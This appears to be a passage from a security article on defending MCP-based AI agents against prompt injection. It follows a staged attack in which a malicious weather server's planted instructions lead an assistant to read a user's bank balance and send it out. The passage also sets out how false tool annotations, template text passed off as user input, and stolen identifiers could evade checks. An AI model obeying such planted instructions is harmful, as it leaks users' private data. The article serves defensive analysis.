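Anthropic has instead begun replacing the prompts with an automated check called auto mode. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In the March tests, it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary calls.

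The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' replies, so instructions hidden in a reply cannot influence it directly. Its default rules block sending data to a service the user never specified, which should cover the weather attack. However, Croce and South used a prompt template, and text from a template can be labelled as a user message. If the check received the text that way, it might treat the attacker's instructions as the user's permission. By August, Anthropic had placed data exfiltration in a category that the check is designed never to approve. That should help if the check recognises the call as exfiltration, but Anthropic reports no test with a malicious template.

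In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts on Claude models running in auto mode succeeded. Without any safeguards, attempts on the same models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

### Declared permissions and honest labels

A declaration would help only if the host enforced it. The weather server's author would write the declaration and could leave out the bank. Enforcing the declaration would then block the transfer, but just displaying it would falsely reassure the victim.

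MCP has no such declaration. The nearest feature is the tool annotation, a server's own label for how a tool behaves. There are four behavioural annotations, and the host should assume the worst when a server omits one:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
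| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool interacts with outside entities | Yes |

In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers acknowledge that an untrusted server can supply false annotations, for example by labelling a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers also write that no host showed annotations in its approval prompts.

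Accurate labels would not have been enough either, because none of the four marks the balance as private. The bank's balance tool is read-only, so a host that skips prompts for read-only tools from trusted servers would fetch the balance without asking the user.

SEP-1913, a proposal by authors from GitHub and OpenAI, would fill that gap. Servers could label the data they return by sensitivity and trustworthiness, and the host could track those labels during a conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists the proposal as a draft. The group responsible can only make recommendations, and its Model Context Protocol page still listed trust and sensitivity labels as under discussion in late November.

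The new labels would also come from servers, so a malicious server could supply false ones. In the weather attack, though, the bank server is honest, and its label would be enough to warn the host that the balance is private, even if the host trusted none of the weather server's claims about itself.

### One rule in the host

The maintainers suggest that annotations could feed a rule such as blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Because the weather server might lie about being open-world, a safer version would rely on the user's choices. Suppose the user has marked the bank server as trusted and private, and has not marked the weather server as trusted. After the bank server has returned any data, the host blocks every call to an untrusted server. The attack would then go like this:

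1. The model calls the forecast tool. The context holds no bank data, so the host allows the call.
2. The model calls the bank's balance tool. The host allows this too and records that the conversation now contains private data.
3. The model calls the weather server's sending tool. The host blocks the call, and the balance does not leak.

The rule works even if the model follows every planted instruction and the user is ready to approve everything.

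Now suppose there is no attack. The user checks the balance and then asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. The forecast call contains only a place and a date, but the host blocks it because it comes after the bank call and goes to an untrusted server. If the user had asked about the weather first, both calls would have gone through.

A less disruptive host could block only calls that contain the exact balance, but it would miss the balance if the model rounded it or described it in words. The host could also ask the user instead of blocking. A legitimate forecast request would then need one click, but stopping the theft would again depend on the user refusing. These prompts would at least be rarer than prompts for every call, and they could warn that the conversation contains bank data.

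The rule must also cover the host's own tools, such as a web browser, or the model could send the balance out through one of those.

### Boundaries between servers

Access boundaries would give users this kind of control over every server. In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot measured the possible benefits and drawbacks of such boundaries. They ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from two existing benchmarks and 137 written for MCP, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models were several generations old by the end of 2026.

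The attack success rate was 47.8 percent with one server, 58.4 percent with two, 67.1 percent with three and 78.3 percent with five. The attacker controlled exactly one server in each case. The increase was not exponential, since the third server added 8.7 percentage points and the fourth and fifth added an average of 5.6 each.

The researchers then compared three levels of isolation for attacks that crossed between servers:

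| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, with no flow allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation blocked most of the attacks, but also about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. A legitimate task can involve two servers, such as when the agent reads a configuration file through one and then queries a database through the other. Asking the user let the agent complete far more tasks. But the 31.7 percent figure assumes that users review each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may click "allow" out of habit. If users behaved like Anthropic's testers, the real rate could be much closer to 61.3 percent.

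Simply instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the rate to 47.2 percent.

Other parts of the study should be read with caution. Overall, attacks succeeded 52.8 percent of the time through MCP and 26.4 percent of the time through direct connections to the same tools. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to the protocol's design, but they do not isolate the cause. Both set-ups used the same planted text and prompting strategy, and a model with direct connections also reads everything in one context. They also cite "v1.0" of the specification, but MCP revisions are identified by date, so it is unclear which text they analysed.

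As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent reproduction of the study. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, cites it, but only in a passage about how servers handle access tokens and sessions.

The NSA recommends that organisations group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, which can be done without waiting for a new protocol. Tools for public data, such as weather, would be kept separate from tools with access to financial or health records. A bank customer could do something similar by using the bank server in a host with no other servers connected. The weather template could then no longer get the assistant to read the balance, but the assistant also could not combine bank data with data from other servers.

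### Signatures and vetting

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a trusted organisation has linked the key to a developer, the signature also shows who published the code. It does not show that the code is harmless. Croce and South could have published their weather server under their own names with a valid signature.

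Signatures are more useful against impostors. A host that required Postmark's own signature would have rejected the copied postmark-mcp package. But if users had accepted the impostor's key, the impostor could have used it to sign the fifteen harmless versions and then the malicious one.

Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension, ATTESTMCP, combines signatures with isolation. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue certificates to servers after checking that the developer controls a web domain or a software package account. Every message would carry a code tying it to its server, and the host would ask the user before data moved from one server to another.

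In tests, ATTESTMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 percent and the cross-server rate from 61.3 to 8.7 percent. The cross-server result is puzzling because ATTESTMCP asks the user by default, which on its own left the rate at 31.7 percent, while 8.7 percent is exactly the result for strict isolation. If ATTESTMCP was tested with strict isolation, users would also complete about a third fewer tasks. The signatures were not tested separately, so isolation may account for most of the improvement.

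Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that ATTESTMCP does not address a server that has valid credentials but serves malicious content. Its protection also depends on adoption, because if most servers remain unsigned, users will probably choose the mode that accepts them with a warning.

A second design also limits what an approved server can do. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that checks a server's signed clearance before the first call, then permits only the tools on a list the operator has approved. The system is already used in the products of Metere's company, Enclawed. In its default open version, the clearance check only warns. For the weather server, a list containing only the forecast and alert tools would have blocked the separate sending tool. But an attacker could have built the theft into the forecast tool instead, and Metere states that the design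 does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools.

Neither design is part of MCP. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes another signing scheme. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but as an individual draft it has no formal standing.

Vetting is meant to check whether a server is safe, which a signature doesn't show. A reviewer might well have asked why a weather server had a tool for sending data elsewhere. However, many users install servers that nobody has reviewed. Of 127 installation guides that Maloyan and Namiot surveyed, 73 percent told readers to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. A review when a server is first listed would also miss a server that becomes malicious later, as postmark-mcp did.

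*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps existing academic and commercial defences to the parts of the MCP system where they operate. Most protect individual tools, and coverage is weaker in the host, the connections and the supply chain through which servers reach users. The weather attack relied on weaknesses in the host and the supply chain.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

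The largest change in July made the protocol stateless. Previously, a host and server began with a handshake, and a remote server could then give the connection a session identifier. Now each request carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of a busy server can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this mainly as a gain in reliability and scale.

The revision also tightened authorization. Hosts must check which service issued a login response when the response names one, and must not reuse credentials with a different authorization service. These rules make it harder to trick a host into sending credentials to the wrong place. They would not have affected the bank theft, because no credentials were stolen or misdirected.

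Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists no rule on what data may pass between servers, and it does not include SEP-1913. The revision did deprecate sampling, which lets a server have the host's model generate text. Attacks through sampling had the highest success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's study, at 67.2 percent. Sampling will keep working for at least a year, and the weather attack did not use it.

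Another new rule forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of other requests. This appears to prohibit what the Deadbugz server did when it rewrote its tool descriptions after three calls. A malicious server can break the rule, so the rule protects users only if hosts check for changes and react to them.

Statelessness may even give attackers more to steal, because servers now depend on identifiers that the model copies from one call to the next, such as the one for the shopping basket. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that prompt injection could expose these identifiers. The specification calls for servers with user logins to check the caller's permission every time, which would make a stolen identifier useless to anyone else, but on a server without logins, anyone who has the identifier has access.

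The Model Context Protocol's maintainers do not expect labels or protocol messages to guarantee that data won't leak. In a March post on the protocol's blog, they assign that job to network controls and sandboxing, which restrict what a program can reach whatever the model or user does. The NSA also recommends isolating each tool and restricting outgoing connections to specific addresses.

These controls would have stopped the theft as Croce and South staged it. A sandbox that let the local weather server contact only its forecast provider would have blocked the connection to the attacker's web page, even after the user had approved the call. It could also have stopped the server from reading the user's private files.

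The same controls would have done much less if the weather server had been remote. The host must be able to contact a remote server to get a forecast, so a filter based on addresses would allow the call that carried the balance, and the server's owner could then read it. To stop that call, the host or a filter that inspects message contents would have to recognise that bank data is going to a weather service. The Model Context Protocol security group sees interceptors, which can examine messages in transit, as the main place to enforce such decisions, but someone still has to decide which transfers to allow.
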